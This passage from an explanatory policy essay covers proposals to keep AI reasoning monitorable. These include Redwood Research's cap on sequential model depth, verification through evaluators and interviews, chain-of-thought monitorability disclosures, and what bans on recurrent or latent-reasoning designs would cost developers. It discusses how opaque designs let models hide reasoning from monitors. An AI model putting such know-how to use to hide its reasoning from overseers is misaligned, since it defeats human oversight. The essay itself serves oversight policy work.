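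If the deepest ordinary models are at 34,000 and grow by 22 percent a year, they will pass a cap of 50,000 in about two years and a cap of 100,000 in a little over five. A cap of 100,000 allows roughly 1,100 layers in a row in a large model, or ten passes of a 100-layer transformer, which a developer could use for ten continuous thoughts. In Roger's terms, it comes to about 4,300 heavy operations, or a little over four seconds of human thought if a heavy operation equals one firing of a neuron. Astral Codex Ten explains the danger with an imagined plot that takes 1,000 layers, though that number is only illustrative.

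The rule would also have to specify the text length at which depth is measured. A model with one M2RNN layer would pass the 100,000 cap at 8,000 tokens and fail at 32,768. One option Redwood offers is to evaluate every model at a context of a million tokens, whatever its official maximum. This would hardly affect ordinary transformers, but it would give a single nonlinear recurrent layer a depth in the millions.

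### Checking a design that nobody may see

Companies treat their architectures as trade secrets, so outsiders can't count the depth themselves. Under Redwood Research's proposal, independent evaluators would verify a company's figures without necessarily seeing the design. They could interview employees, and employees could tell them if the figures were false. The company would publish its counting method and apply the same method, including any trick it had used to find a shallower circuit, to open models.

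The company would state its depth as a multiple of an open model's, so outsiders could relate a figure such as "three times the depth of Gemma 3 27B" to a known design. They can't do this with OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-4.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood includes prototypes because a company can abandon a design more easily early in its research. Companies would also disclose roughly how much of their research budget goes to designs that could hide more reasoning, and whether their agents exchange hidden states or caches. Measuring depth largely fails to capture these exchanges. About every six months, outside experts would review the evidence on monitorability, run their own tests and publish the results, leaving out trade secrets.

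These interviews would be weak evidence for a legal cap, since the staff who know the design best have the most to lose if it fails. They are better suited to public reporting, where a false figure could embarrass the company later. An inspector enforcing a ban would probably need to see the code.

Test results are easier to disclose because they reveal little about a design. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers give outsiders access to chains of thought and publish four indicators. Two cover whether the text reads naturally and whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The other two cover how well monitors detect problems and how much the chain of thought helps them. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none publishes all four, though each has been reported by at least one frontier developer. The Frontier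 Model Forum also recommends standard monitorability tests, with the results included in the documents that accompany new models.

### What each rule would cost

A ban on recurrent layers would be a heavy burden on developers today because it would cover Kimi-K3 and the other hybrids they already use to save memory. The depth cap would allow all of these. Among published designs, its clearest immediate effect would be to rule out hybrids with one nonlinear layer.

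Allowing only language-rooted outputs would forbid DiffusionGemma, invented tokens and fast agent systems such as LatentMAS. A bit limit would allow invented tokens but forbid text diffusion altogether. The rule on gradients would forbid TTT-E2E and the Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer, both of which save time on long texts. The two rules based on tests forbid no design in advance, but a company could lose everything it spent on a training run if the finished model failed the test.

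Developers would probably lose little today from a ban on designs with very long hidden chains. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that, besides the loss of parallel training, deeper models take longer to process each batch of data. Training runs rarely last more than six months, so a deeper model trains on fewer batches, and larger batches help only up to a point. But companies now spend much more on reinforcement learning, where a model has to produce its answers step by step anyway, so recurrence is much less of a disadvantage. Developers will therefore probably lose more from a ban in the future.
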